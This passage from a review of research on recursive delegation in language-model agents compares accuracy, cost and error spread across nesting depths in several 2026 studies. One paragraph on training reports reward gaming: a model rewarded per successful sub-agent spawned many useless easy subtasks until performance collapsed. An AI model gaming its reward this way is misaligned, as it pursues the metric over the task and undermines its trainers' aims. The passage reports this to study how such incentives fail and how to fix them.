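Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a mistake in a subtask may corrupt the final answer, especially in a deep tree, but they argue that a single run of the same length would carry the same risk. Delegation also offers some protection, because a bad idea that a sub-agent tries and abandons never enters the parent's context. This does not help if the sub-agent returns a wrong answer.

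One test of the approach used small games of Go, in which a model had to work out whether the player to move could force a win. The recursive model opened a new context for each position and returned only "win" or "lose". It reproduced the whole search correctly for 91.8% of positions, compared with 73.4% for a model that kept everything in one context. On longer searches than those in training, the recursive model got 38.5% right and the other got 1.0%. The recursive model needed at most 54 tokens in context at once, while the other needed up to 16,356.

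These searches avoid most of the losses in He's model. A one-word answer has almost nothing to omit, whereas a summary of 11 files can leave out most of their contents. The task also splits in an obvious way, which the model learned from an exact solver. Even so, accuracy fell by more than half on the longer searches. A second experiment, on logic puzzles, showed a similar decline. After training on easy and medium puzzles, the model solved 98% of new easy puzzles and 95% of new medium ones, but only 64% of hard ones, where guessing would give 50%.

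### Experiments that varied the depth

*SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) let agents save useful sequences of tool calls as small programs called skills. In the flat version a skill could use only basic tools, and in the nested version it could also call other skills, up to ten levels deep. On 126 tasks, nesting lowered GPT-5.2's success rate from 90% to 79% and more than doubled the tokens it used. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 96% of tasks either way but used over 50% more tokens with nesting.

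In one failure, a low-level skill was fetching profiles for an encyclopedia of dog breeds and returned an empty temperament field for a rare breed. The skill above it crashed when it tried to split that field into words, which also stopped the skill compiling the encyclopedia. Chen and colleagues add that a hidden bug in an early skill spreads to every later skill built on it.

This is good evidence that nesting can spread errors, since the main change was letting one skill call another. But the levels were programs, which fix only the problems they were written to handle, whereas a person who received a profile with a blank would probably carry on with the other breeds. Such a hierarchy therefore probably corrects a smaller share of its errors than one made up of agents that read one another's reports.

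Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, varied the depth of recursive language models, which keep a long text outside the context and write code to search it or send pieces of it to other models. At depth 1, the models that receive the pieces must answer directly, while at depth 2 they can also delegate.

| Model and task | No recursion | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, find one hidden item | 100% | 85% | 70% |
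| Kimi K2, find one hidden item | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| DeepSeek v3.2, combine facts from the whole text | 0% | 42.1% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K2, combine facts from the whole text | 86.6% | 60.0% | 55.0% |

The second level never helped, and for DeepSeek it raised the average time to find a hidden item from 89 to 345 seconds. In one run, when asked about "magic numbers" in the text, the model listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics from its training data. In other runs, models returned a line of code instead of an answer.

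Each figure comes from a single run of 20 questions, so the fall from 85% to 70% is a difference of three questions. DeepSeek's rise from 0% to 42.1% is also misleading, because without recursion it had found the answers but written them in the wrong format. The results show that these two models handled a second level badly without training for it, but there are too few results to measure how much an extra level reduces accuracy.

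### Losses that come from poor delegation

A system that allows deeper delegation can score lower for reasons other than depth. *StateAct* (2026) reports that its system for operating a computer scored 61.6% with flat delegation and about 58% in two versions that allowed recursion. Depth cannot explain this gap, because the agents used recursion on only seven of 108 tasks and never nested it.

The sharpest fall in accuracy comes from tests of deontic reasoning, or applying written rules to the facts of a case. In *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 problems about airline baggage fees. It answered 86.3% correctly with all the rules in its prompt, 88.9% when it could search them with ordinary tools, and 12.5% when run as a recursive language model. On tax calculations, its accuracy was 54.3% with the rules in the prompt and 11.4% as a recursive language model.

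This setup had a supervisor and workers but no deeper levels, so the collapse does not show what happens as a hierarchy grows. Dou and colleagues did not trace its cause, but the rules may be hard to divide among workers. A baggage rule may depend on a definition or exception elsewhere in the text, and a worker who sees only part of it may apply the rule wrongly. The calculations also need every part to be right. On yes-or-no questions about tax law, GPT-5.1's score barely changed, from 0.700 to 0.683 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yes-or-no answers are easier to get right by luck, and a slightly wrong figure may not change them.

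*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined which tasks split well and found that adding levels did not reliably help. It represents a task as a graph, with a link wherever one step depends on an earlier one. The best places to split the task are links that are the only connection between two parts, because the sub-agent then needs little from the rest of the task. On command-line tasks with many interlocking steps, a single GPT-5.6 Luna agent scored 77%, while three general methods for dividing the work scored 69% to 73%. On everyday assistant tasks, a method that split only at those links scored 74%, compared with 62% for a single agent.

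Models also misjudge when to delegate. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) marked 89 of 166 office tasks as worth delegating. GPT-5.6 Sol used sub-agents on 93.5% of the tasks that did not need them, and MiniMax-M3 failed to use them on 79.7% of the tasks that needed them. When delegation turned a success into a failure, the most common cause was a sub-agent's failure spreading to the main agent.

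To measure the effect of better delegation decisions, Ding and colleagues gave a DeepSeek model a plan that said when to delegate and to whom. The model followed the plan almost perfectly. It solved about as many tasks as it did alone and took slightly fewer steps, but cost roughly three times as much. In this test, good delegation avoided most of the harm but didn't improve the results. Kimi K3 was the only one of the eight models that solved more tasks, worked faster and cost less when it delegated.

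### Training models to delegate

Gandhi and colleagues obtained much better results from deep trees by training a model to use them. Their main test was a crafting puzzle in which making one item requires other items, which require others. They trained the model on puzzles with four to six levels of ingredients. On puzzles with seven to nine levels, it solved 88% when it could delegate to copies of itself, compared with 20% for a version trained to work alone. The whole puzzle fitted within the second version's context, so a context limit does not explain the difference.

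In training, each copy earned a reward for solving its own subtask, and in some experiments the parent earned a bonus when its sub-agents succeeded. When the bonus depended on the number of successful sub-agents, the model started many of them on easy, useless subtasks, and its success rate eventually collapsed. Basing the bonus on the proportion that succeeded prevented this. The bonus based on number gave the agent much the same incentive as Downs's officials, who gain from enlarging their own departments.

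The trained agents also adjusted depth to the task. They usually delegated only once to read long documents, but went about three levels deep on web research questions that both versions could answer. Delegation raised the number of research questions solved from 12 to 20 out of 50, but it took 18 times as long on the questions that both versions solved, because each search depended on the previous one. On the hard crafting puzzles, where sub-agents could work in parallel, delegation was 2.5 times faster despite taking nearly three times as many steps.

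These experiments show that deep delegation can work well when a model has practised it and receives a check on whether each subtask succeeded. In the crafting puzzle, that check was exact. The experiments do not show that depth itself caused the improvement, because Gandhi and colleagues did not compare the deep trees with a version limited to one level. The delegating model also received much more feedback in training than the lone version, through the rewards for subtasks.

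### What deployed agents do

Agents rarely delegate, and their sub-agents almost never delegate further. In a study of 7,244 Claude Code and Codex sessions, 7.8% used a sub-agent. Agents that did delegate usually started one sub-agent at a time, and none of the sub-agents started its own. The products' limits may explain part of this, since Codex allowed only one level of sub-agents by default as recently as June 2026.

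If cost did not matter, He's model would recommend at least two tiers in 70% of these sessions. A more realistic version includes the cost of tokens and leaves out the benefit of protecting the root. Delegation becomes worthwhile on large tasks because a flat agent rereads a growing context at every step. Two tiers deliver more than one for the same money once the budget would cover about 400 findings from a flat agent. This version recommends delegation in 0.7% to 11.3% of sessions, depending on the values used. With the protection restored, the model fits the sessions only if harmful errors affect fewer than about one item in 10,000, although tools visibly fail almost 5% of the time. He concludes that treating any error as fatal is probably too harsh.

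The match does not mean that agents weigh these drawbacks. Most agents that delegated did so near the start of a session, and a fuller context made them slightly less likely to start delegating. They may respond to how hard a task looks at the outset, since *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) found that coding agents generally started more sub-agents on harder tasks.

Requiring agents to delegate can backfire. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), agents had to build a server that runs a language model efficiently, and they started no sub-agents when delegation was optional. When required to delegate at least five subtasks, GPT-6.1 Sol spent 28% of its main agent's tool calls on coordination and completed eight full tests of its server, compared with 21 when it worked alone.
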